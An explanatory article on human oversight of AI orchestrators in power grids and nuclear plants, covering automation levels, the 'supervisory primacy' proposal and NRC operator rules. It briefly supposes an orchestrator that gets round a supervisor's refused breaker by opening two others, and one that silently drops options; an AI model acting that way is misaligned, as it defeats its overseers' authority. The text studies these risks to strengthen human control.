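# Supervisory primacy: human authority over AI orchestrators in nuclear and energy operations

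## AI orchestrators and the control of plants and grids

An AI orchestrator is software that breaks a goal into steps, assigns those steps to tools or other AI agents, and proposes or issues the resulting commands. Most are built around a large language model, which is trained on text and can turn a request in ordinary words into a written plan. Researchers have begun to build such systems for electricity grids and nuclear plant control rooms, where the orchestrator answers to a supervisor, the qualified person responsible for the plant or grid. Supervisory primacy is the principle that the supervisor's decision prevails over the orchestrator's wherever an action could have serious consequences. How this principle applies in practice depends on how people and machines already share control, as they have since long before AI.

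Suppose a grid control room has to take a transmission line out of service on Thursday morning so a crew can replace its insulators. An engineer types the request, and the orchestrator splits it into parts. It calls a power-flow solver, a program that computes how electricity will redistribute over the remaining lines, and checks whether any would overheat. It reruns the solver many times to see whether the grid would hold if one more line or generator failed during the work. Then it drafts the switching sequence: open the circuit breakers at both ends, open the disconnectors (switches that isolate a line but cannot safely interrupt a heavy current), test that the line is dead, and connect it to earth. The order matters because opening a disconnector under load can draw an arc and injure anyone nearby.

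At this point the software has produced only a document, a switching sequence for an operator to read and carry out. If its builders also connected it to the interface that moves the breakers, the software can carry out the same sequence itself with no further human step.

Parts of an AI orchestrator for the power grid already exist. *GridMind* (2025) describes a planner that reads a user's request and assigns it to specialised agents, one for the economic scheduling of generators and one for testing how the grid would withstand failures. The software checks each result against operating limits before it writes an answer. These checks are needed because a language model can produce a believable number without calculating it, and nothing in the model enforces the physics of power flow or the heat limit of a line. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, therefore recommends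 that trusted solvers produce every figure and that a "verification gate" test it before an operator sees it.

*Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) gives one of the clearest accounts of how an orchestrator works, using a system designed for a mine's operations centre. The orchestrator does no specialist analysis itself. It reads a short description of each available tool, chooses which to call, retries when a call fails, and returns an answer that cites the calls behind it. The tools therefore largely determine what an orchestrator can do to a plant. An orchestrator that serves as a research assistant when connected to a document archive becomes part of the plant's controls if it can operate a valve.

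### The layers of plant control

*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) gives a way to tell which of the two one is dealing with. Bye, who works on the Halden project on people and technology in nuclear plants, starts from the control loop, which includes human operators and covers all the functions that "directly influence the plant state in real time".

Automatic controllers form the innermost layer. A typical one keeps the water in a tank at a set level by measuring the level, comparing it with the target, and opening or closing a valve in proportion to the error. Plants have used such controllers for decades without anyone approving each valve movement. Bye mentions a case from the chemical industry in which a conventional controller could not manage a tank, but a trained machine-learning agent did so perfectly. Bye thinks a nuclear plant would first need such an agent to be confined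 to few inputs and outputs, so that engineers could test it for its intended use and limit the damage it could do.

Bye calls the protection system around the controllers the safety loop. This separate equipment shuts the plant down automatically when something goes wrong. Engineers have traditionally secured it with diverse designs, analogue backups and formal methods. The nuclear industry has been wary of putting even ordinary digital electronics in this layer, and Bye judges it unready for AI.

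The next layer is the control-room crew and the staff who work local controls in the plant. For them, AI could suggest a diagnosis, guide operators through a procedure, or filter alarms, which can arrive faster than anyone can read them during a disturbance. Bye also draws a path in which AI bypasses the crew and runs the plant, though operators can still interrupt it. Bye doubts that ordinary industrial plants will be allowed to run without human oversight. A reactor on the moon might be an exception, because the worst accident there would harm few people.

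Maintenance planning, design and the study of past incidents are off-line work, done outside the control loop. The people who use tools for this work are mostly engineers, who are not watching the plant minute by minute and have time to check the output. Rules are lighter and new methods arrive sooner. Off-line work can still affect operations, because a maintenance mistake can leave a hidden fault that appears months later, when an operator needs the equipment.

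Bye mainly argues that a tool's user and function should set the requirements it must meet, whatever technology it uses. Bye sees no regulatory concern when an engineer plans improvements using a language model that searches decades of incident reports. But if the same model, unchanged, gives its answers to operators during a disturbance, it becomes an advisory system inside the control loop and needs to be tested as one.

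The kind of AI still matters because it determines how hard the requirements are to meet. Engineers can, up to a point, validate that a machine-learning controller gives the same output for the same input, whereas a language model may invent information. Bye contrasts a model that answers correctly 94% of the time with nuclear process control, where failure rates are around one in a million. If both figures are treated as failures per use, which is a rough comparison, the model fails more than 10,000 times as often. That gap is acceptable for an off-line search tool but not for reactor control.

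This is an expert's argument, not an experimental result, but it fits orchestrators well. One difficulty is that an orchestrator, unlike a tank controller that stays in its layer, has no fixed place on Bye's map, because it may call a maintenance database, a simulator and a command interface within a single task. The prudent course is to class it by the most consequential tool it can reach. *NuHF Claw* (2026), which proposes an AI agent to support procedures in nuclear control rooms, makes the compatible argument that giving an agent unconstrained authority to execute would violate defence in depth, the practice of stacking barriers so that no single failure causes an accident.

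### Supervisory control and levels of automation

Engineers studied how automation changes people's work long before language models existed. The standard account is Thomas Sheridan's theory of human supervisory control, which grew out of systems such as aircraft autopilots and industrial robots. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) summarise its five stages in *The Work Behind Delegation*. To reduce a reactor's power, for example, the supervisor first plans how far and how fast it should fall and which limits apply, then teaches the control system by entering the target and the rate. The supervisor monitors the instruments as power comes down, and intervenes if the reactor departs from the plan, either by revising the instructions or by taking more direct control. Afterwards the supervisor learns from the episode and plans the next one differently. A short loop runs from intervening back to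 teaching, and a long one runs through learning back to planning.

Sheridan's machines mostly carried out instructions that a human had specified. An orchestrator works out for itself how to reach the goal, which changes the supervisor's work. Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced programmers supervise AI coding agents and found that five stages were no longer enough. Their revised scheme has seven: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets (turning repeated guidance into reusable instructions). Review is a separate stage because somebody has to work out what the agent did. The sessions lasted about 40 minutes and concerned software, where a bad change is often easy to undo. Opening the wrong breaker may not be easy to undo, so a control room would have to do more of its review before the agent acts.

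Supervisory control describes the human's job. A companion model describes how much of the work the machine takes, and Bye cites it for the different degrees of autonomy a plant might allow. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published it in 2000 as *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. In the switching example these are reading the flows on the lines, running the solver, settling on a sequence, and moving the breakers. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For the choice of decisions and actions, the model uses a ten-level scale that goes back to work by Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978. In paraphrase it runs:

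| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human if asked |
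| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |

A single level of automation therefore describes an orchestrator poorly. Suppose an orchestrator gathers data and runs solvers by itself, suggests one switching sequence, and leaves an operator to switch the breakers. It is highly automated in the first two stages, is at level 4 in the third, and takes no part in the fourth.

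### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawmakers more often use a coarser vocabulary. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, define its terms for critical infrastructure, with examples from power grids. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a high-impact action until a person approves it. They assign restoring service and reconfiguring the network to this mode. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt, override or take back control, which they consider suitable for steady operation and predictive maintenance. With the human out of the loop, the system acts within preset limits and without routine human involvement, as when it balances load within milliseconds and people are physically too slow to take part. They add a fourth mode, human in command, in which people set the goals, safety limits and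 escalation thresholds that the AI must work within.

The most important boundary for authority is the one between a human "in" the loop and a human "on" the loop, which falls between levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale. The supervisor can refuse an action at either level, but at level 5 the action needs the supervisor's approval, while at level 6 it proceeds unless the supervisor vetoes it in time. If a supervisor spends two minutes on an unrelated alarm while an orchestrator's proposal to operate breakers waits on another screen, a level 5 system will still be waiting for approval, but a level 6 system with a 60-second veto window will already have operated the breakers.

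Sharma and Pursiainen treat the modes as ideal types and expect real systems to run several at once. Nuclear plants already do, with a protection system that acts without human approval and a crew that makes other decisions itself. However, writers use the terms differently. When Bye insists that humans must be in the loop, this means the control loop, where Bye expects their role to shift from manual operation towards monitoring and review. Sharma and Pursiainen would class much of that as "on the loop".

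### AI in American plants in late 2026

American reactor owners adopted AI quickly in 2026, mainly to search records and prepare paperwork. AI tools were offered at nearly all of the country's 94 reactors that year and accepted at most of them, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* report excerpted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). These figures cover AI products in general. One supplier, Nuclearn, counts more than 65 American partners for software that helps plants search their data and file documents with the government.

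The best-documented example is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant. Atomic Canyon, a California start-up, built it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the Electric Power Research Institute and the Nuclear Energy Institute, three industry bodies that chose the company through a competitive process, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). Atomic Canyon began in 2023 by downloading about 53 million pages of public documents from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025). In November 2024 the company announced an installation at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, reportedly the first on-site use of generative AI at an American nuclear plant.

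NIVA went on general release in August 2026 with two functions, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). A Knowledge Assistant uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions. An Operating Experience Assistant finds records of relevant past events by meaning as well as by keyword. Austin's *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (2026), presented at a regulator's symposium in March, showed that NIVA uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches passages from a store of documents and a language model composes an answer from them. The answers carry citations that staff can open and check.

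None of the launch coverage says how many plants use NIVA. "Fleetwide availability" means only that commercial plants belonging to the industry bodies can have it. A six-month pilot preceded the release, and World Nuclear News names one early adopter, Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors. The company's phrase "everyday operational use" can also mislead, since it refers to the daily work of staff. *IEEE Spectrum* was explicit that NIVA and Nuclearn's models report to humans and stay well away from plant operations. NIVA retrieves knowledge and moves no equipment, so it belongs with the off-line work on Bye's map. Because it issues no commands, it is not an orchestrator in the sense used here.

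Its next function, a Troubleshooting Assistant, lies closer to the boundary because it would produce plans for dealing with degraded components. Austin's March timetable placed it in the second quarter of 2026, but in August a pilot was still planned for later in the year. According to the trade journal NEI Magazine, it would take operators through technical problems step by step and suggest where equipment may have failed, with citations so that engineers can verify the advice before they act on it. That protection depends on engineers opening the citations, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The assistant remains an off-line tool if a maintenance engineer consults it the day after a disturbance, but an operator who consults it during the disturbance brings it into the control loop, even though it still controls nothing.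 IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026) reports that Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects people to keep the operating decisions for a very long time, citing regulation and risk.

Other projects aim to automate reactor control. Patel (2026) reports in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* that engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, the first such experiment in the United States. Larson (2026) describes in *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* a $60 million partnership between Microsoft and the Department of Energy whose aims include automating reactor control with AI. Idaho National Laboratory is working with NVIDIA on a project called PROMETHEUS. POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026) describes the project's goal as the first demonstration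 of an autonomous reactor driven by AI.

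## What supervisory primacy means

Once an AI system can send commands to a plant, its builders must decide in advance what happens if the supervisor disagrees with its plan. *Supervisory Primacy* (Flores Montano, 2026) gave one answer its name and illustrated it with MILO (Modular Intelligent Learning Orchestrator), an orchestrator for power grids, nuclear facilities and similar settings. Flores Montano founded JM Automated Solutions, the company developing MILO.

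The paper starts from a weakness in suppliers' promises of human control. A supplier can assure a plant that a human can always override the AI, yet build the override as an ordinary software setting, so that anyone able to change the setting can remove the override. Flores Montano wants human authority built into the software so that no one can remove it without rebuilding the program from its source code.

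### Flores Montano's proposal

The proposal makes three commitments. The first is that before taking any action classed as consequential, the orchestrator shows the operator what it proposes and why, then waits for the operator's decision. The usual alternative is to act at once and leave an override available, but the action may be over before the operator can use it.

The second commitment is a permanent log. The orchestrator records every command there before sending it, so investigators can reconstruct events even if the program crashes midway. The third is that engineers compile eight "integrity constraints" into the software the plant installs, so no setting can turn them off.

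Four of these constraints concern decisions. The system recommends actions but never compels them. It widens the operator's options and never narrows or pre-empts them. It explains each recommendation in plain language. The operator can always override it. Each override is logged, but managers may not use the log entry against the operator. This protection matters because an operator who expects a reprimand for every override will probably override less.

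The other four constraints protect the operator as an employee, because Flores Montano also intends MILO to measure and support operators' performance. MILO may compare operators only with their own past performance and may not become a surveillance tool. The institution's documented rules govern their data, and an ethics board and outside auditors review the arrangement.

Flores Montano names four mechanisms that carry out the commitments. The audit-first command-and-signal substrate logs messages before delivering them. Reflex arcs before fanout can halt equipment automatically, before a human knows of the problem. Pre-execution gating checks consequential actions before they run. The voluntary pathway for side effects prevents one finished action from setting off the next.

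The paper describes a design and reports no validation. It is a preprint by Flores Montano, who invented the product it illustrates, has applied for a patent and discloses the interest. Flores Montano leaves it to future work to measure how quickly operators can override the system under stress and whether the log stays complete when someone deliberately kills the program. The company has submitted MILO to the Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's AI programme, and the submission was still under review in May 2026.

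A more serious gap for anyone who wants to apply the principle is that the preprint offers no taxonomy of consequential actions. It leaves the classification to each deployment, even though Flores Montano calls it the real design choice. If routine actions need approval, the plant cannot keep up with its work, and if operators get too little time for each decision, approval becomes a formality. An owner could also technically comply with the principle by classing almost nothing as consequential.

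### Five conditions

Flores Montano states the principle partly in terms of MILO's own parts, which makes it awkward to apply to anyone else's system. The five conditions below restate it in general form. They are an analysis built from the preprint and from wider research on human oversight, and no regulator or standards body has adopted them. An orchestrator operates under supervisory primacy, for a given class of consequential actions, if:

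1. the supervisor's order prevails whenever it conflicts with the orchestrator's plan;
2. no action in the class begins until the supervisor has approved it;
3. the supervisor can stop the orchestrator by means that do not need its cooperation;
4. the supervisor has the information, time and skill to judge what it proposes;
5. nobody can quietly switch any of this off.

A supervisor's order has to bind whatever the orchestrator does next, including any new plan it makes. Suppose the supervisor refuses to let the orchestrator open a particular breaker, and the orchestrator, whose goal is still to isolate the line, isolates it by opening two others. It has complied with the order, narrowly read, but overridden the supervisor's decision.

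The approval condition puts the supervisor in the loop, so an action cannot proceed without their approval. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls a supervisor in this position a gate, and one who is only on the loop a switch. If an action goes ahead when the supervisor does nothing, the supervisor is only a switch, even if they have a prominent button for intervening.

The stop has to work even when the orchestrator itself has gone wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists interruptibility separately from human oversight among its principles for managing AI agents. It also describes AI behaviour that undermines control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. A stop command typed into the same conversation as the orchestrator's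 other instructions works only if a language model interprets it correctly and follows it. A switch that cuts the orchestrator's connection to the breaker controls works without depending on the model, and the plant's ordinary controllers keep running.

The condition about information, time and skill draws on the paper *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which gives four requirements for a person overseeing an AI system to be able to reduce its risks. The person must be able to make a real difference to what happens (causal power), know enough about the situation and the effects of each intervention (epistemic access), have command of their own attention and actions (self-control), and want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions).

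Supervisory primacy does not require fitting intentions. A supervisor who approves a reckless plan out of impatience still has the final say. Primacy determines who has authority but does not guarantee that the person will use it well. The condition about judgement, unlike the other four, is a matter of degree. A supervisor can understand a switching plan thoroughly, roughly or hardly at all, so somebody has to decide how much understanding is enough.

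The last condition requires that other people find out about any removal, but it does not prohibit removal itself. A plant may need to take a faulty approval system out of service, and anyone with the source code and the key that signs new versions could rebuild MILO without its constraints.

None of the five gives the supervisor authority over the plant's protection system.

### Responsibility, override and oversight

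Plants already name a responsible person for almost everything, but formal responsibility only determines who answers for the outcome, which is not enough for supervisory primacy. A utility could make its shift supervisor responsible for all switching and then let an orchestrator carry out the switching overnight. That supervisor would have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the agency to do so, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that this kind of oversight can create an illusion of control.

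An override alone can meet the condition that the supervisor's orders prevail. If engineers wired it separately from the orchestrator, it can also meet the condition that stopping the orchestrator doesn't require its cooperation. But an override works only on actions already under way, and only if the supervisor notices them in time.

Human oversight is a much broader idea than either. Gaube and colleagues define it as deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system, and they judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It may include an engineer studying weeks of results and retraining the model, or a compliance officer enforcing a contract. An operator of low-risk equipment could have excellent oversight of this kind without ever approving an action in advance.

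Baum and Laux distinguish more sharply between overseeing a process and taking part in it. For them, an overseer stands outside the process and corrects it, so someone who must approve every action is, in that role, part of the process rather than its overseer. If that person clicks "approve" without really judging, the process has an approval step but no oversight. Under supervisory primacy, one supervisor does both jobs, approving the plan and then watching for signs that it was a bad one. Baum and Laux expect this to cause trouble because people who helped to make a decision lose some of the distance they need to criticise it. They suggest giving a second, independent person a view of the overall pattern, or having the system show where the operator's judgement departs from an independent benchmark. Their argument is conceptual, but the worry is plausible in a control room, where a supervisor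 who has just approved a switching sequence is badly placed to be the only check on it.

### Two rival formulations

Kang, Yang and Amin (2025), in *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance*, had already proposed a design with similar aims. In their design, one central layer controls all traffic between AI modules, information systems and people, and enforces ten criteria. Their criterion on human governance, as summarised in the paper, is that authorised people should supervise, validate or be able to override every critical decision. Under that wording, the ability to override a decision is enough, even if nobody supervises or validates it.

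Their detailed text is stricter. High-risk actions stop at a review gate, where the reviewer sees the system's reasoning and the alternatives. The most serious actions need approval from more than one qualified person. In their medical example, a clinician must approve a change of medication in writing before any order reaches the pharmacy. For drugs with a narrow margin of safety, a second clinician must also review the change independently and sign.

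The two designs differ most over how hard the rules should be to change. Kang and colleagues let an organisation revise its machine-readable policies without restarting the system, if it records every version and sets time limits on exceptions. Flores Montano wants any change to the core constraints to require a rebuild. Live changes seem more practical for a grid, because its operating limits shift with the weather and equipment condition, but they protect the supervisor only if somebody reads the record of changes. Kang and colleagues, like Flores Montano, leave empirical validation to future work, so there is no evidence from operation to show which approach is better.

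In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) raise a deeper challenge by doubting that approving individual actions is the right main tool. In their example, an AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If the head reviewed each reply, she might as well write them all herself. Instead, she sets out in advance what they call a normative agenda: the purposes of the work, the limits of the agent's authority, the considerations it should weigh, and the triggers for handing a decision back to her. The agent acts within this agenda, and she later inspects what it did and revises the agenda.

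Speed is only part of their case. In one version of the example, the secretary declines meetings all week, each time for a sensible reason, but most of the people it turns away happen to be students who need supervision. The same thing could happen under supervisory primacy, because approval gates are poor at catching harm that builds up across many acceptable decisions. A grid supervisor might approve a year of sound maintenance schedules one at a time and notice only afterwards that the postponed jobs had piled up at one ageing substation.

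The two approaches do overlap. Deciding which actions count as consequential is a form of anticipatory oversight, and an agenda's triggers can include a requirement for approval. The approaches conflict when an agenda lets the agent take consequential actions on its own within set limits, which might satisfy Baum and colleagues but would fail the approval condition. Even so, Baum and colleagues argue that an owner should delay deploying an agent if it cannot reliably follow an agenda or if the owner cannot inspect and revise that agenda. They think the record of current agents supports delay.

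### Three hard cases

Suppose a supervisor has a working stop button but cannot see the orchestrator's plan. The orchestrator is moving a hospital's power supply from one line to another. It has disconnected the old line but not yet connected the new one when the supervisor, uneasy about an unfamiliar reading, presses stop and leaves the hospital on its emergency generators. This arrangement fails the condition about information because the supervisor did not know what stopping would do. The button itself worked, so it was not what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, a control that only seems to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. An approval gate would not fix the lack of information, because the supervisor would be approving steps without knowing where they led.

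The next case is harder to judge because the supervisor makes the final choice, but only from options the software has selected. An orchestrator offers three ways to take a line out of service, all on Thursday. It has already ruled out waiting until Sunday, when demand is lower.

An experiment suggests that the supervisor may not notice anything missing. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 online participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible responses. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four, two or one of them, because a simulated AI blocked the rest. They could also reject all the available responses. In the final round, every response led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

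Participants with only one available response felt less responsible for the outcome than everyone else, but Faas and colleagues found no significant difference among the groups with two, four and six. The AI could therefore remove four of the six responses without measurably weakening people's sense of responsibility. Participants rejected every option in fewer than 2% of decisions. They were lay people in a simulation with nothing at stake, and licensed operators may well be more suspicious. Still, the result is a reason not to treat supervisors' reports that they feel in charge as proof that they are.

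If the screen shows which options the software dropped and why, and the supervisor can order one of them or something else entirely, the short list in this example is a convenience and the supervisor is still in charge. Otherwise the orchestrator has displaced the supervisor, because it decided not to wait until Sunday and nobody approved that decision. Flores Montano's constraint that the system must never narrow the operator's options goes further and seems too strict, since sorting through possibilities is much of what an orchestrator is for. A workable version would allow any narrowing that the supervisor can see and undo.

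The definition is hardest to apply when two authorised people give contrary orders. For example, a shift supervisor might tell the orchestrator to continue a switching sequence while an engineer with equal access tells it to stop. The condition that the human's order prevails assumes a single human, or at least a single order. Flores Montano writes of "the human operator" and gives no rule for disputes. Baum and colleagues set aside cases with several people in charge because their analysis of responsibility does not easily extend to such cases.

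Kang and colleagues require two people to approve the most serious actions. This answers part of the question, because an action does not start if the two disagree. The rule does not help once a sequence is half finished, when continuing and stopping can both be dangerous.

The orchestrator must not settle the dispute itself. If it follows whichever order is closer to its own plan, its plan has prevailed, even though a human gave the order. The organisation therefore has to rank the two people in advance for each kind of action. This ranking has to come from licences, procedures and law, not from software. More precisely, then, the first condition is that the order that prevails is that of the person who holds authority over that action at that moment.

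### The argument from accountability

Most arguments for human approval start from the mistakes an AI system might make. Flores Montano argues from accountability, and says that full autonomy would be unsafe even if no individual decision were unreliable. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. After a serious incident, investigators need to establish what the decision was, who or what made it, on what information, and with what review.
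2. If the orchestrator was fully autonomous, they cannot reconstruct this.
3. If they cannot reconstruct it, they cannot hold anyone accountable.
4. A system that leaves nobody accountable is unsafe for high-consequence work, however good its decisions are.
5. So human authorisation should be the default for consequential actions in such work.

The opening premise is hard to dispute. The argument fails at the premise about reconstruction, because autonomy and record-keeping are separate properties. An orchestrator running without any human involvement could log every input, every command and the version of the model that issued it. MILO's own emergency reflexes are a counterexample. They can halt equipment before anyone knows of the problem, and Flores Montano says that the log covers them from the first signal to the halt. If a reflex can be both autonomous and traceable, so can other actions.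 The need for traceability shows, at most, that good records are necessary.

One reply is that a log of this kind shows which version of a model chose to open a breaker, but not who judged that opening it was acceptable, whereas an approval links a person to the decision.

That is true, but there are other ways to make a person answerable. Baum and colleagues argue for strict moral answerability, under which whoever set the agent's terms owes an explanation and justification for harm within the scope of their role. This includes harm they could not have foreseen, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. They are blamed only if the explanation fails. A utility could name such a person for an autonomous orchestrator even if no one approves its actions. Approval can also be little more than a signature. In the drone experiment, people who could only accept or reject a single action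 felt less responsible for the crash, and Faas and colleagues warn that overseers in such a position may end up as scapegoats.

A better reply drops the claim about records and argues that approval matters because it comes before the action, when harm can still be prevented. If an orchestrator is about to open a disconnector that is still carrying current, a supervisor who reads the plan may prevent an arc and an injury that even a perfect log could only help explain afterward. Better logging cannot remove this reason for approval, which is strongest where the harm is serious and irreversible.

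This reply makes the argument depend on how reliable people and machines are at particular tasks, which is the question Flores Montano hoped to avoid. Approval prevents harm only if supervisors catch errors that the orchestrator and its automatic checks would miss, and it is worthwhile only if they do so often enough to justify the delay and the good actions they wrongly refuse.

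## Who may operate a reactor

Long-standing American regulations settle much of the question of whose orders count when an AI orchestrator works at a reactor. They specify who may operate the controls, who must agree to other changes that could affect the reactor's power, and who must be in the control room. Officials wrote these rules for human crews, so they apply awkwardly to AI, but they still bind any owner who installs it.

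The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the regulator, sets operating rules for today's plants in Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Since April 2026, developers of new plants have been able to apply under Part 53 instead. The two parts differ sharply on whether a human must be able to refuse a change in reactor power.

### The rules for existing plants

Section 50.54 lists conditions of reactor licences, and paragraphs (i) to (m) deal with operators. Under paragraph (i), the owner may not let anyone manipulate the controls except operators and senior operators, whom the NRC licenses individually. The exceptions are trainees and people loading fuel, who must work under the direction of a licensed person who is present.

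*Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, the text of Part 50 in the government's online eCFR, defines a reactor's controls as apparatus and mechanisms "the manipulation of which directly affects the reactivity or power level". Reactivity measures how far the chain reaction is from holding steady, and power rises when it is positive and falls when it is negative. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, are the most obvious example of a control.

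Paragraph (j) covers other equipment that may affect reactivity or power. Suppose a technician opens a valve that sends colder water towards the core. In most American reactors this raises the power, because colder water is denser and slows more neutrons to the speeds at which they readily split uranium. The technician doesn't need an operator's licence to turn the valve, but may do so only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls.

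Under paragraph (k), a licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. The owner must designate senior operators to direct the licensed work of other operators (l). A plant with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on site for each shift, and one of the senior operators must be in the control room at all times (m). A senior operator must also directly supervise any alteration of the core, such as refuelling, and can have no other duties while doing so.

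These rules already include a form of approval before action. Under paragraph (j), the valve stays shut until a licensed operator consents. But the wording does not clearly require separate consent for each movement. An operator could plausibly consent to a whole test procedure and then watch the technician carry it out. An owner might want to treat an orchestrator's plan the same way, with one consent covering twenty steps. That would be safe only if the orchestrator could not change the plan afterwards without getting consent again.

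### Does an orchestrator "manipulate" the controls?

Part 50 defines "controls" but not "manipulation", so if an orchestrator sends a command that moves a control rod, it is unclear whether the software, a person, or nobody has manipulated the controls.

Existing automation suggests that software does not manipulate anything in the legal sense. Many pressurised-water reactors have a controller that automatically moves the rods to hold the coolant at a set temperature. That controller is part of the apparatus, and nobody treats it as an unlicensed operator. The licensed operator who put it into automatic mode is still responsible for the controls.

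The licensing rules support the same conclusion because they are about people. In the eCFR, Part 55, which governs operators' licences, applies to "any individual who manipulates the controls", so an orchestrator cannot hold a licence. An operator cannot lend it one either, because *§ 55.53 Conditions of licenses* bars assigning or transferring a licence. The section also limits each licence to the facility for which the NRC issued it and the controls it specifies.

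A more sensible reading of the licensing rules is that a licensed person must make the decision that the machine carries out. If software could never count as manipulating the controls, an owner could avoid the rules by replacing the crew with a program, which would defeat their purpose. But plants would have been breaking the law for decades if every automatic rod movement counted as manipulation.

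If an orchestrator proposes reducing a reactor's power to 90% and the operator enters the new target by hand, the operator has manipulated the controls and the orchestrator has given advice. If the operator presses "approve" and the orchestrator enters the target, the result is probably the same, because the software has carried out the operator's decision. If the orchestrator chooses the target and enters it unprompted, no licensed person has made the decision, and the action is hard to reconcile with paragraph (i). This is an interpretation of the text, and a prudent owner would get the NRC's agreement before relying on it.

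An orchestrator can also conflict with these rules without touching any equipment. Part 55 also applies to any individual the owner makes responsible for directing an operator's licensed work, and section 50.54(l) requires that individual to be a senior operator. An orchestrator that divides a power reduction into steps and sends them to the operators' screens as a work list comes close to directing the operators. The problem goes away if a senior operator first reads the plan and adopts it as an order. Flores Montano's constraint that MILO may recommend but never compel would help, provided the crew actually feels free to ignore what appears on the screen.

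The NRC's guidance has the same problem on a larger scale. The Southwest Research Institute, a contract research organisation, searched the agency's regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways of meeting its rules, for places where AI might not fit. It found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories. The main one was implied manual actions, where a guide assumes that a person will do the task. If a guide calls for someone to verify a valve's position, for example, an owner who has software do it cannot tell whether that satisfies the guide. These gaps create ambiguity but do not prohibit anything. Still, gaps in so many guides suggest that much of the human role in nuclear plants rests on an unwritten assumption, and that an owner could erode that role without breaking any explicit rule.

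### Part 53 and plants that depend less on people

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed Part 53 in October 2024 for advanced reactors of any technology. The agency received 152 submissions containing 915 separate comments, according to its *NRC Response to Public Comments* (2026).

For staffing, Part 53 sorts plants by how much they would depend on people in an accident. At an interaction-dependent-mitigation facility, someone must act, such as by starting a pump, to keep an accident within the safety limits. A self-reliant-mitigation facility is designed to stay within those limits without human help. An example might be a small reactor that shuts itself down as it heats up and then loses its remaining heat through the vessel wall.

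Interaction-dependent plants need operators and senior operators with individual licences, much as under Part 50. Self-reliant plants may use generally licensed reactor operators. A general licence comes from the regulation itself and covers anyone who meets its conditions, so these operators do not apply to the NRC individually. Their employer trains and tests them under a programme that the NRC oversees.

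The eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements* contains the main rules on authority. It bans unlicensed people from manipulating the controls in nearly the same terms as Part 50, but also allows generally licensed operators to do so. Like Part 50, it does not license software. Only interaction-dependent plants must designate senior operators to supervise the others. At a self-reliant plant, a generally licensed operator can supervise changes to the core.

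A less visible change concerns equipment other than the controls. Part 50 requires the knowledge and consent of an operator at the controls, while Part 53 requires only that an operator monitor plant conditions while someone uses the equipment. In the cold-water valve example, an operator under Part 50 can hold up the work by withholding consent, but the Part 53 paragraph gives the operator no such veto. This moves the operator from in the loop to on the loop. An owner can still require consent in its own procedures, and would have to do so if it wanted supervisory primacy.

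Section 53.740 also leaves out the requirement that an operator be at the controls at all times. Instead, the owner must follow an NRC-approved staffing plan until the plant has permanently closed and its fuel is out of the reactor. This flexibility matters most to developers who want to run many small reactors remotely. In Purdue University's *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026), the nuclear engineer Stylianos Chatzidakis describes staff in one control room monitoring several reactors hundreds or thousands of miles away, which would cut operating costs. An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to set up high-volume licensing for microreactors, the smallest designs and the most likely candidates for remote or autonomous operation.

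### Who may refuse a demand for power

Part 53 departs furthest from the idea of a human veto in its rule on load following, a plant's automatic change of output in response to demand signals from outside. Paragraph (f) of section 53.740 permits it if something or someone can immediately refuse a demand that could challenge safe operation or that the state of the equipment rules out. At least one of the following must have that ability:

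- an automatic protection system set to act earlier than the one credited with protecting the reactor;
- an automated control system;
- an operator, a senior operator or a generally licensed reactor operator.

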